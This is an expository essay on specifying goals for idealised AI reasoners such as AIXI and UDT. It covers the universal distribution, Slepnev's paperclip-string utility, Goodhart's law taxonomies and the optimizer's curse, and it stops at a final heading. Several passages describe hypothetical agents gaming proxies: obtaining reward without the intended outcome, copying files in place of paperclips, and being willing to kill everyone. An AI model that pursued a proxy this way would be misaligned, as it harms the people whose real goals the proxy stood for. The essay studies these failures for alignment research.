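# Proxy goals, Goodhart's law and the universal distribution: specifying utility for idealised reasoners

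## Background: idealised reasoners, proxies and the universal distribution

An idealised reasoner is a mathematically defined agent with unlimited computation that takes whatever action best serves its stated goal. Nobody can build one, but researchers in decision theory and AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want) study such agents because an agent that pursues its goal perfectly also acts on every mistake in the goal. These mistakes are hard to avoid because nobody can write down health or a good life as a formula. Designers instead specify a proxy, something they can measure, and an agent that pursues the proxy hard enough can fail to achieve what the designer wanted. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

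Some of these stand-ins use the universal distribution, which assigns a weight to every finite string of bits, with more weight on strings that short programs produce. Ray Solomonoff introduced it in 1964 as a foundation for prediction. Theorists later used it to specify goals as well, partly because it lets a designer refer to things in the real world without first knowing the world's physics.

### The goal, the proxy and the discrepancy

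A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability that the action leads to that outcome. An idealised reasoner takes the action with the highest expected utility.

The intended goal, V, assigns each outcome a value that reflects what the designers want. The proxy, U, is the quantity the agent gets in place of V. The discrepancy, E, is U − V for a given outcome. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses different letters but also expresses the proxy metric as the sum of an intended goal and a discrepancy.

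Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* lists everyday proxies, including step count as a measure of health. Suppose a fitness tracker awards one point per thousand steps, and an all-knowing doctor could score the real health benefit of an evening on the same scale.

| Evening | U | V | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A walk of 6,000 steps | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| A swim, with the tracker in a locker | 0 | 8 | −8 |
| The sofa, with the tracker on the dog | 15 | 0 | 15 |

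The 15 is an expected value, since the dog runs up 20,000 steps three times in four and otherwise the tracker falls off at the door. An agent that maximises V goes swimming, while one that maximises U puts the tracker on the dog. U and V differ only slightly for the walk, which is the kind of evening people had in mind when they chose the measure, but they differ greatly for the dog, which is the option a determined maximiser finds.

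Neth distinguishes proxies that omit some of what matters, proxies that include everything relevant but combine it by too simple a formula, and proxies that measure something else that merely tends to accompany what is valuable. The equation E = U − V covers all three because it only defines E as the difference between U and V. E may depend on V, so the equation does not assume that U is just V plus a little noise. Decision theory normally fixes a utility function only up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change its choices. A discrepancy of 15 therefore means nothing until U and V share a unit and a zero point.

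### Programs, complexity and weight

The reference machine is a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program. It reads its input one bit at a time, from left to right, and a program is exactly the string of bits it has read when it halts. No program can therefore be the beginning of a longer one, because the machine would halt before reading the extra bits. A set of programs with this property is called prefix-free.

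The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, contrasts a string of one million ones with a random string. A program for the ones needs an instruction to print ones and a description of the number 1,000,000. Hutter's bound for describing a number n is log n + 2 log log n bits, up to an additive constant, or about 29 bits plus that constant for 1,000,000. A typical random string of the same length has no program much shorter than itself.

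K looks only at the shortest program for a string. The universal distribution, m, counts them all, and each program of length n that outputs x adds 2^(−n) to the weight of x:

m(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p that output x.

The online encyclopedia MathWorld intuitively interprets this sum, m(x), as the chance that a stream of random bits begins with a program for x. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) illustrates this with a string of one hundred ones. Random coin flips produce the string directly with probability 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30), but they are far more likely to produce a program for it, because the program can be short.

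The weights of all strings sum to at most 1. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) proves this by matching each program with the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion begins with that program's bits. Each bit halves the interval, so a program of length n gets an interval of length 2^(−n). Two intervals overlap only if one program is the beginning of the other, which cannot happen in a prefix-free set. The intervals therefore fit between 0 and 1 without overlapping, so their lengths sum to at most 1. Without the prefix-free condition the bound can fail, as *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) points out. If every bit string counted as a program that halts, the two strings of length 1 would contribute a total of 1, the four strings of length 2 would contribute another 1, and the sum would grow without limit.

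A toy machine with four programs is enough to show the arithmetic.

| Program | Interval | Output | Weight it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1/2 | 0101 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 to 3/4 | 1111 | 1/4 |
| 110 | 3/4 to 7/8 | 0101 | 1/8 |
| 111 | 7/8 to 1 | none (never halts) | 0 |

Two programs output 0101, so m(0101) = 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, while m(1111) = 1/4. The total is 7/8, and the remaining 1/8 is the weight of the program that runs forever. The complexities are K(0101) = 1 and K(1111) = 2. The shortest program for 0101 supplies most of its weight. A similar result holds on any universal machine, where, by Leonid Levin's coding theorem, m(x) and 2^(−K(x)) differ by at most a constant factor. Unlike the toy machine, which gives every other string a weight of zero, a universal machine has programs for every string, so every string has some weight.

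Nobody can compute m exactly, because no general method can tell whether a program will ever halt. Running more programs for longer only raises an estimate towards the true value. By the invariance theorem, changing the reference machine shifts K(x) by at most a fixed number of bits, the same for every x. It therefore changes m(x) by at most a fixed factor, but that factor can be large.

To predict a growing sequence, Solomonoff's method uses a close relative of m, which adds up the weights of programs whose output *begins* with the bits seen so far. The main result, which Hutter and colleagues state, is that if a computable process generates the sequence, the method's expected squared errors sum to at most (ln 2)/2 times the complexity of that process, however long the sequence runs. For a process with a 1,000-bit description, the limit is about 347. This bound is why theorists treat the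 universal distribution as an ideal starting point for an agent that knows nothing yet.

### Two idealised reasoners: AIXI and UDT

In 2000, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* combined Solomonoff's prediction with sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing actions over time. The result is the agent now known as AIXI. In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. Its hypotheses about what produces these inputs are all the programs that take in its actions and output observations and rewards. A program of length n starts with weight 2^(−n), and AIXI discards it as soon as its output contradicts the actual history.

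To choose an action, AIXI looks ahead to the end of its lifetime, works out the total reward that each plan would bring under each surviving program, averages these totals by weight, and takes the first step of the best plan. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the whole agent into one line. Slightly abbreviated, it reads:

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₜ) · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

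Here aₖ is the action in cycle k, the r's are the rewards from now until the last cycle t, and ℓ(q) is the length of program q. The alternating maxima and sums represent the agent's later choices and what it might observe between them. The final sum runs over the programs that would produce the entire history, including the possible future.

Suppose one cycle remains and only two programs are consistent with AIXI's observations, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter has four times the weight of the longer, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The left-hand button gives a reward of 1 if the shorter program is the true one, and the right-hand button gives a reward of 5 if the longer program is. Otherwise each gives nothing. The expected rewards are 0.8 and 1, so AIXI presses the right-hand button even though the longer program is less likely to be the true one.

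Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, explain that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with these weights. An agent specialised for a particular environment may still do better there, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI may never settle on the best behaviour if its universal prior is badly chosen. AIXI is also uncomputable, and because it considers only computable environments, it cannot represent itself as part of the world. Standard AIXI can only maximise a reward that comes from outside. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, remove this restriction by extending the definition to other utility functions.

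Updateless decision theory (UDT) treats the agent as part of the programs it reasons about. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) considers a decision algorithm S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sense data, and must return an output Y. If S returns Y, every program that calls S on X as a subroutine receives Y, as does any program containing different code that is logically equivalent to S. The designer therefore gives the agent a list of programs to care about and a utility function over their execution histories, which are complete records of how the programs run. One of these programs represents the physical universe, or several candidates do if nobody knows which is right.

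A short note by McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule compactly. Let H stand for one combined set of histories, with one history for each program on the list. The agent computes, for each possible output Y,

expected utility of Y = Σ M(X, Y, H) · U(H), summed over all H,

and returns the Y with the highest value. M is what Dai calls a mathematical intuition. It gives the probability that the programs would run as in H if the algorithm returned Y on input X. In a later version, UDT1.1, the agent first chooses the best complete table of responses, one for every input it might receive, and then looks up the entry for the input that arrives.

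A UDT agent is called "updateless" because it doesn't strike out programs that conflict with its experience, as AIXI does. It keeps its whole list and considers only what its output would change. Dai's first worked example is counterfactual mugging. The agent starts with $100, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the agent is asked for its $100. If it lands tails, a predictor works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives it $10,000 if so. An agent that updates on seeing heads compares $0 with $100 and refuses. A UDT agent still counts both branches. If the predictor is reliable, a policy of paying is worth half of $0 plus half of $10,100, or $5,050, against $100 for a policy of refusing, so the UDT agent pays. The two approaches agree in ordinary situations. In another of Dai's examples, where balls are drawn from an urn one by one, the best outputs for a UDT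 agent are the usual probabilities given the balls already drawn.

Dai leaves open how the mathematical intuition should work and how to translate people's preferences about the physical world faithfully into preferences about programs. Any error in that translation is a discrepancy between U and V.

### Why theorists remove the limits on computation

A chess program may lose a game because its search was too shallow or because it scored positions wrongly, and the loss alone does not show which. An unlimited search removes the first explanation. *Unbounded analysis*, an article on method in alignment theory, uses chess as its central example. In 1950, Claude Shannon described a perfect player that searches the complete tree of legal moves, 47 years before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes that chess,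 Go and backgammon become trivial with infinite computing power. The rules of these games already define winning, but nobody has written down an equivalent definition for an agent acting in the world, and no amount of computation supplies one.

An idealised reasoner does not miscalculate or overlook a better plan, so if it brings about something its designers hate, the error must be in the goal. AIXI can still bet on the wrong hypothesis, because it starts out knowing nothing. But the designer also specified the distribution behind those bets, and where that distribution is part of the goal's definition, a flaw in it is a flaw in the goal. *Unbounded analysis* counts Hutter's proposal as a watershed for a related reason, which is that AIXI was the first fully specified agent whose failure to share human values could be stated exactly.

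The method has known weaknesses. Nobody can run the agents, so mistakes that a test would catch can go unnoticed, and a careless simplification can remove the difficulty under study. The article also warns against introducing symbols without saying how to work out their values, such as a Greek letter for the "ideal goodness" of a chess move. V is a symbol of this kind, but U needs a definition the agent can act on. Arguments about idealised reasoners can therefore show that U and V differ for certain outcomes, but finding the size of the difference requires further assumptions about V. These arguments also do not directly provide engineering advice. Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not by itself explain how to build a modern engine.

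### Four places where the universal distribution can enter a goal

Writers on these subjects use the universal distribution for four different jobs, and the discrepancy arises at a different point in each.

An agent's goal can be to raise a probability under the universal distribution. The December 2011 post *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* suggests choosing a bitstring that describes the shape of a paperclip and asking a UDT agent to make that string more probable under the distribution. U is then m(x) for the chosen string x, and V is whatever the designer valued in the things that x describes. The idea that an agent could influence m(x), a fixed mathematical object, depends on the fact that some of the programs in the sum defining m(x) contain the agent.

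In AIXI, the universal distribution supplies the agent's beliefs about its world and its reward. The proxy is the reward signal, and the distribution's weights only determine which actions the agent expects to increase it. V is what the people who set up the reward hoped it would measure. The proxy and V differ wherever the agent can get a high reward without bringing about the state of affairs those people wanted. Because the agent considers every computable hypothesis about where its reward comes from, it will consider all the ways to do this.

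A designer who does not want to settle on one utility function can use the universal distribution as a prior over candidate goals. Each program that assigns values to outcomes is a candidate for V. Shorter programs start with more weight, and evidence such as human behaviour then changes the weights. U is the resulting weighted mixture. Whether U is close to V depends on how complex V is compared with the other candidates that fit the evidence. Many candidates fit human behaviour, which includes mistakes and bad habits.

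The universal distribution can also model a hypothetical person. Under indirect normativity, a designer defines the goal as whatever a particular person would conclude after long reflection in good conditions. Nobody carries out the reflection, so the definition needs a model of how it would go. The designer can get one from the universal distribution by taking a detailed record of the person, keeping the programs that reproduce it, and letting those with the most weight continue. The agent then pursues the conclusions of whatever those programs simulate, which may not be the person, because a program can reproduce the whole record without simulating that person.

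## Asking an agent to make a bitstring more probable

Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, published *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* on the forum LessWrong on 23 December 2011. The post addresses how to turn preferences about the real world into preferences about programs, a problem Dai had left open two years earlier. Even if a designer who wanted more paperclips knew which program is our universe, its history would be a record of particles, fields or something physicists haven't thought of yet. The designer would need a rule for identifying paperclips in that record, and the rule would also have to work on every rival candidate for the laws of physics.

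Slepnev's way round this is to stop looking for paperclips in histories and to give the agent the goal

U = m(x).

Here x is the string that describes a paperclip. The designer supplies x and the definition of m but no physics, because the sum defining m already covers any programs that simulate our universe. The agent has to work out which programs in the sum contain worlds that include it, and what it could do there to shift more of the weight to x.

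Making a bitstring x more probable seems impossible at first, because m(x) is a mathematical constant for a given reference machine and no action can change it.

### How an agent controls a fixed number

Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) uses Newcomb's problem to explain what "control" means here. One box holds $1,000. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a second box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent returns 1 to take the second box alone or 2 to take both. Nesov writes this as a program, world(), which has no inputs and calls agent() twice, once to decide what goes in the second box and once to pay out. The code of world() completely determines its output. Replacing both calls with the code of agent() would leave no variable for the agent to set.

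The agent doesn't know that output before it decides, but it can prove things about it, such as:

if agent() = 1 then world() = 1,000,000, and if agent() = 2 then world() = 1,000.

Nesov calls a statement like this a moral argument for returning 1. The agent's code makes it take the action with the best proven consequence, so it returns 1, and world() outputs 1,000,000. The value of world() was 1,000,000 all along, because agent() is an algorithm that returns 1 in this situation.

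In another version the predictor runs agent2(), a differently written program that computes the same answer as agent(). An agent that looked only for copies of its own code would conclude that it controlled the payout but had no influence on the prediction, so it would take both boxes. Nesov therefore wants the agent to work out for itself, from the definitions of the two programs, how the outcome depends on its decision. The agent would have to do the same for m, because the definition of m never mentions the agent.

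Since agent() returns 1, the statement "agent() = 2" is false, and in logic a false statement implies everything. If the agent could prove that it won't return 2, it could also prove that returning 2 earns a billion dollars, and its search for the best consequence would go wrong. An agent with limited time normally has to decide before it can find such a proof. An agent with unlimited computation needs another safeguard. In the one described in the discussion under Nesov's post, the agent takes any action it proves it will not take. If its reasoning is sound, it can then never find such a proof.

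The toy machine with four programs shows how this carries over to m. Suppose the program 110, which has weight 1/8, now runs the agent's algorithm and prints 0101 if the algorithm returns *a* and 1111 if it returns *b*. The other programs are unchanged.

| The algorithm returns | m(0101) | m(1111) |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8 | 1/4 |
| *b* | 1/2 | 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 |

Only one row is true, and the agent's algorithm determines which. An agent with the goal of raising m(0101) returns *a*. The steps are the same on a universal machine. Some of the programs in the sum simulate worlds in which a computer runs the agent's algorithm. The algorithm's output affects what happens next in those worlds, and therefore any string that a program reads out of them. Each possible output therefore has its own value of m(x), and the agent returns the output with the highest value. Slepnev describes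 this as picking from several possible universal priors.

The same argument applies to objects other than m, such as Chaitin's constant, which is the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs that halt (7/8 on the toy machine). If a program runs the agent's algorithm and halts only if it returns *a*, then returning *a* adds that program's weight to the constant. The agent therefore has some control over the constant's digits, and those digits encode which programs halt. A program that could look up which programs halt would be more powerful than any ordinary program, and the halting problem for such programs is harder. Repeating this step gives a sequence of ever harder halting problems, closely tied to the arithmetical hierarchy. Programs at every level can run the agent, so the agent has some influence at every level.

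The agent has the same modest kind of influence in each case, though it seems a lot of power for one computer. Some facts about programs depend on what the agent does, but the agent can use this only where it can work out *how* they depend on its choice.

### Printing a string and finding it in a world

Let x be a 400-bit description of a paperclip. The most obvious program for x contains all 400 bits and prints them. It is about 400 bits long, so it adds about 2^(−400) to the weight of x.

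Another kind of program simulates a world and outputs the data at a certain address, which specifies where to look and how to convert what is there into bits. Suppose the world's laws take 100 bits to write down and the address takes 150. The program is then 250 bits long, and if x is at that address, it adds 2^(−250) to x's probability. That is 2^150, or about 10^45, times as much as the program that prints x directly adds.

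The printing program adds 2^(−400) whatever the agent does, so this term doesn't affect how the agent's options compare. The agent can affect the other program by putting x where that program will look, which it can do in several ways.

| What the agent arranges | Weight this adds to x |
|---|---|
| One copy of x at a 150-bit address | 2^(−250) |
| A million copies, each at its own 150-bit address | about 2^(−230) |
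| One copy at a 120-bit address | 2^(−220) |

More copies help because each one gives x another program. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, an essay on measures of simplicity, points out that having many programs is another way for something to be simple. But one copy in an easily described place adds about a thousand times as much as a million copies in obscure ones. The agent will want to put x at every landmark it can reach, and to make as many methods of reading the world as possible return x. However, if the addresses form a prefix-free set, as programs do, the addresses' own weights sum to at most 1, so programs of this form with these 100-bit laws can add no more than 2^(−100) in total.

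The example makes the agent's influence look simpler than it would be. The designer typed x into a computer, so before the agent does anything, the world contains a copy that some program finds. The agent's influence is only the probability it adds to what x already gets from that copy.

Most 400-bit strings also have no program of 250 bits or less. There are fewer than 2^251 such programs and 2^400 strings, so at most one string in 2^149 has one. If the designer had chosen x by tossing a coin 400 times, in a world whose laws don't determine the results of coin tosses, a program that simulates this world would have to include either the results or an address for the branch of history in which they happened. Either one typically takes about 400 bits. Simulating a world and looking up a string in it gives a short program only for strings that the world's laws tend to produce, and the outline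 of a common office product may well be one of them.

### Paperclips, happiness and staples

In Slepnev's main example, somebody gives the agent the paperclip string and connects its output to the internet. The agent finds our world among the programs in the sum and notices that a computer in it is running the agent's own algorithm. It then remakes the world to look like a paperclip from as many points of view as possible.

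Even a designer who wanted only paperclips might be disappointed, because a computer file can produce a read-out that matches x as well as a paperclip can. Suppose it takes a 200-bit address to find a steel paperclip and convert its shape into the 400-bit description, while a file containing the description has a 150-bit address. The file adds 2^50 times as much weight as the paperclip, so the agent would have to make about 10^15 paperclips to add as much weight as one file, even though the file adds nothing to V if V counts paperclips.

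Slepnev is also frightened by a better-intentioned version, because decent people might try it. They could work out which computational descriptions of the human brain correspond to happiness, then ask an agent to make those strings more probable. Slepnev thinks this could work and could even be better than an AI built with no regard for people, but he thinks we would still lose many human values. He ends the post by asking anyone who invents a sufficiently powerful reasoning device not to do this.

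In the third example, the goal is a healthy balance between paperclips and staples. If A is a paperclip string and B is a staple string, the agent minimises |m(A) − m(B)|. This quantity compares two totals that each run over all programs, so it isn't an ordinary expected utility, which is an average over possible worlds. If the programs outside the agent's control give B slightly more weight than A, the agent will favour paperclips in our world to close the gap, and somebody living here would see no balance. Slepnev's general point is that goals of this kind don't always look like utility maximisation from inside the worlds they cover.

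Another, simpler problem with the balance is that the difference is zero whether A and B each have a weight of 2^(−250) or 2^(−400). An agent can therefore reach the target by getting rid of every paperclip and staple. A designer who wanted plenty of both would do better to ask the agent to maximise the smaller weight.

Slepnev thinks the agent would be willing to kill everyone, like AIXI, but probably wouldn't sabotage itself by mining its own processor for silicon, or become solipsistic. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* explains the underlying weakness in AIXI. Solomonoff's method allows only sense data and actions to pass between the reasoner and the world, so AIXI has no accurate model of what happens to its reasoning when someone takes the computer apart.

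Christiano's *AIXI and Existential Despair* (2011) describes two beliefs that such an agent might hold. It may believe that its outputs simply appear in the world, which gives it no reason to protect its hardware, or that it has no control over anything, which gives it no reason to prefer one action to another. An agent that is unsure which is true still acts on the first belief, because it expects its choice to make no difference if the second is true. By contrast, the UDT agent considers programs in which its computer is a physical object like any other. If it mines its processor halfway through the job, those programs end up with fewer copies of x.

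### The cost of reading a string out of physics

All of this depends on short addresses, and commenters under Slepnev's post questioned whether they exist. A computer's memory is a collection of particles, and a quantum description of those particles looks nothing like the bits they store. One reply was that a relatively short program turns the description into the bits. A sceptic strongly doubted this and suggested that, in many cases, finding and interpreting the memory could take more data than specifying the universe and the memory's contents together.

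The sceptic suggested a test using Golly, software that runs Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Golly comes with a ready-made pattern that works as a computer. The test was to run the pattern for a while, then try to extract the contents of that computer's memory from the raw data with a hex editor, which displays a file byte by byte. The person who had claimed that the program would be short then backed down, explaining that the claim was about a universe containing only the memory.

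By a rough count, the sceptic is right when the string is short. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres, so specifying a randomly chosen cubic millimetre takes about 298 bits. Specifying one second out of the last 13.8 billion years takes another 59. With 100 bits for the laws of physics, the total is 457 bits, not counting any decoding, and printing a 400-bit string directly takes fewer. Places near landmarks can be specified in fewer bits, but most places are not near one.

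For long strings, finding the string in a simulated world takes fewer bits than printing it directly, because the length of an address hardly depends on how much data is stored there. Suppose the laws, the location and the decoding take 5,000 bits to specify. Printing then takes far fewer bits for a 400-bit string, but for a string of a million bits, the size of a small photograph, finding it saves about 995,000 bits. The designer could therefore meet the objection by replacing the rough outline of a paperclip with a detailed scan, but this would make the goal worse, because every copy of the file will match a million-bit scan in every bit, while no two steel paperclips will.

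A better reply to the sceptic came up in the discussion of *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, a later post on the same forum. The post describes an agent that wants gliders, small patterns that travel across the Game of Life grid, and looks for them in every possible universe. One reader asked how such a goal could cover a Game of Life running on an ordinary computer. The author answered with two programs. P outputs a description of our universe, and h extracts the cells of the game from it. The computer stores the cells in a fairly natural way, so h should be fairly short, and P followed by h is then a single program with significant weight.

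The author gave no estimate of the length of h, so this doesn't settle the question. It does show the flaw in the Golly exercise, which tests how hard it is for a person to find h, when the weight depends only on h's length. The sum includes h whether or not anybody ever writes it, and an agent with unlimited computation will find it.

Even if the sceptic is right about the lengths, the agent still acts, because an expected-utility maximiser takes the better option however small the margin. Suppose reading x out of our world takes a 457-bit program. Putting x in the right place then raises m(x) by 2^(−457). This is tiny beside the 2^(−400) from the printing program, but the printing program contributes that amount whatever the agent does.

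Long addresses do affect *where* the agent directs its efforts. If reading a string out of our physics takes a long program, worlds with shorter read-out programs carry more weight, and the agent will sacrifice our world to them if it can't serve both. Some programs in the sum contain no world. One runs the agent's algorithm on a blank input and prints the output. An agent with UDT1.1's table of responses can therefore raise m(x) without producing any paperclips by returning x on a blank input, and it can still pursue its other plans on every other input.

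The glider proposal uses a fixed encoding to turn histories of the game into strings, and a commenter pointed out that a contrived encoding could make the agent do something silly. The author replied that such an encoding would need to be about as complex as a reference machine contrived to have the same effect. Switching between two encodings changes the weights by a factor of at most about 2^K, where K is the complexity of the conversion.

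In prediction, theorists accept a factor of this size because evidence corrects it, and the commenter said it causes at most K errors. Evidence does not correct a utility function in this way. Two designers could give their agents the same paperclip string but use different reference machines, one of which favours some distant world over ours by a factor of 2^100. The agent with that machine would keep preferring the distant world however much it learned about either world.

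## What Goodhart's law says, and the kinds of failure grouped under it

Slepnev's agent would fill the world with computer files instead of steel paperclips. This sort of failure is usually called Goodhart's law, although the British economist Charles Goodhart meant something narrower.

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but couldn't set it directly, so they began targeting the money supply. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had followed national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property crash explained some of the trouble, but the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures the banks had chosen as targets. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls telling a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it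 "for control purposes". He meant this as a throwaway joke and had no deeper theory behind it.

The popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audits of British universities. Her claim is broader than Goodhart's. He predicted that a relationship between two quantities that economists had observed for years would weaken when a government relied on it. Strathern's version doesn't require earlier statistics, so even though nobody has used a formula like m(x) to count paperclips, people can still apply her version to it.

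Neither wording explains why the measure fails. Goodhart later gave two reasons. People change their behaviour to meet a target, and the authorities who set the target like to report success, so they may overlook this manipulation. Neither reason applies to a lone agent that maximises a formula.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) distinguishes four mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a simple model of each. Suppose a basketball coach wants skilful players (V) and chooses them by height (U).

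| Kind | What goes wrong | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A high U is partly luck | The tallest applicant is good, but less good than the height suggests | The highest U is still the best bet |
| Extremal | U and V stop going together when U is extreme | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk | A moderately high U works better than the highest |
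| Causal | Somebody raises U in a way that doesn't raise V | The coach gives the team thick-soled shoes | The failure disappears if the coach only picks players and doesn't alter their height |
| Adversarial | Other people exploit the coach's use of U | Applicants lie about their height | The failure disappears if nobody else knows what the coach measures |

**Regressional.** In the simplest model, U equals V plus independent random noise. Suppose skill varies between players with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a trial game adds noise with a standard deviation of 5, both normally distributed. Skill accounts for 80% (100/125) of the variance in trial scores, so players who score 30 points above the mean are, on average, only 24 points above it in skill. The coach should still take the top scorer, and can use a second trial to better estimate that player's skill. Regressional failure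 is the mildest of the four but the hardest to avoid, because no proxy is perfect. Its severity depends on how often the noise produces very large errors.

**Extremal.** Garrabrant's mathematical example also starts with normally distributed quantities, but only some combinations of U and V are possible. Suppose U and V each have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and U² + V² must be below 100. At U = 3 the average V is about 2.4, and the limit hardly affects it. At U = 9.9, V can't be higher than about 1.4. Somebody who picks the point with the highest U from a small sample will usually get a high V too, but as the sample grows, the chosen point approaches U = 10 and V = 0. The correlation in ordinary data doesn't reveal this, because points near the limit are so rare.

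Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways an extremal failure can arise. The designer may have fitted too simple a formula, such as a straight line through the early part of a curve. Or the world may work differently at the extremes. Wind speed, for example, increases with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer.

The dog wearing a fitness tracker is a **causal** failure. On a randomly chosen evening when the tracker shows 15,000 steps, its owner has probably been for a long walk. Putting the tracker on the dog produces the same reading without the walk. A causal failure can happen without any mistake about the facts, since the owner knows that the dog is taking the steps. Slepnev's agent fails in the same way when it copies the paperclip file.

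A failure is **adversarial** when someone other than the person relying on the measure causes it, as when an insurer gives discounts for high step counts and its customers put their trackers on dogs. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known example is a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Garrabrant considers adversarial failure the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. His adversarial category also includes the programs in the universal distribution that predict well for a while in order to gain influence later.

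Goodhart himself later helped to model the adversarial kind in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). In this model, people can alter the data that a statistician uses to score them, but larger alterations take more trouble. Suppose a lender's formula adds 2 points for each unit of some reported figure, and inflating the figure by *a* units takes a²/2 points' worth of trouble. An applicant does best by choosing a = 2, which adds 4 points for 2 points' worth of trouble. If every applicant does this, every score is 4 points too high.

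A lender who knows these costs can make its predictions as good as before by subtracting 4 from every score. Applicants still inflate their figures, because anyone who stopped would lose 4 points to save 2. In this model the regularity doesn't have to collapse, but everyone bears the cost of manipulation that no longer gains them anything. The correction works only if the lender knows the cost of cheating and that cost is the same for everyone.

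*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the classification's adversarial category is too broad to be of much use, and that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is a good one. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, but that relationship doesn't collapse in the trial-game example. A score 30 points above average predicts 24 points of extra skill both before and after the coach starts to select on it, so he is disappointed only if he forgot to allow for the noise.

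### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call that disappointment the "optimizer's curse", a term James Smith and Robert Winkler introduced in 2006. When somebody estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high, even if each estimate is unbiased (neither too high nor too low on average).

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reproduces their examples and gives a short proof. Let "chosen" be the option with the highest estimate and "best" the option with the highest true value. Then

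estimate(chosen) − value(chosen) ≥ estimate(chosen) − value(best) ≥ estimate(best) − value(best).

The first step holds because no option has a higher value than the best one, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than the chosen one. The last difference is zero on average because the estimates are unbiased, so the disappointment on the left is zero or more on average.

Suppose several options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates averages 0.85, the highest of five averages 1.16, and the highest of ten averages 1.54. The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options differ in value. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case, and Smith and Winkler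 (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced the mistake to an error in their simulation. Shared errors also weaken the curse, because an error that raises every estimate equally doesn't favour any option.

In these examples the analyst expects too much but still makes the best choice available from the estimates. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, argues that the curse is an over-optimistic forecast rather than a bad decision. But this holds only when the estimates are about equally reliable. In Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example where the decision is bad too.

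An agent has ten possible actions. Five are truly worth 10, and the agent's estimates of them have noise with a standard deviation of 2. The other five are truly worth −20, and the noise in their estimates has a standard deviation of 100. All the estimates are unbiased. The chance of choosing a bad action follows in four steps:

1. The highest of the five good estimates averages 10 + 1.16 × 2, or about 12.3.
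2. For a bad action to beat this, its estimate must be at least 32.3 above its true value, which is 0.323 standard deviations.
3. A normal variable stays below that level with a probability of about 0.627.
4. All five bad estimates stay below it with a probability of about 0.627⁵, or 0.097.

The agent therefore chooses one of the bad actions about 90% of the time. Using the average in step 1 instead of the full distribution makes almost no difference. The highest estimate among the bad actions averages −20 + 1.16 × 100, or 96, while the action the agent takes is worth about −17 on average. Choosing at random would give an average of −5.

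Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation, giving noisier estimates less weight. Suppose the agent starts by assuming that actions are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. An estimate of 96 with noise of 100 then shrinks to 96 × 400/10,400, or 3.7, while an estimate of 12.3 with noise of 2 shrinks only to 12.2. The agent now picks a bad action less than 1% of the time. This works if the agent has the right prior and knows how noisy each estimate is. Ben-Haim asks where anyone would get these distributions, and Yudkowsky adds that a wide enough search will find the places where they are wrong.

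### Goodhart's Curse

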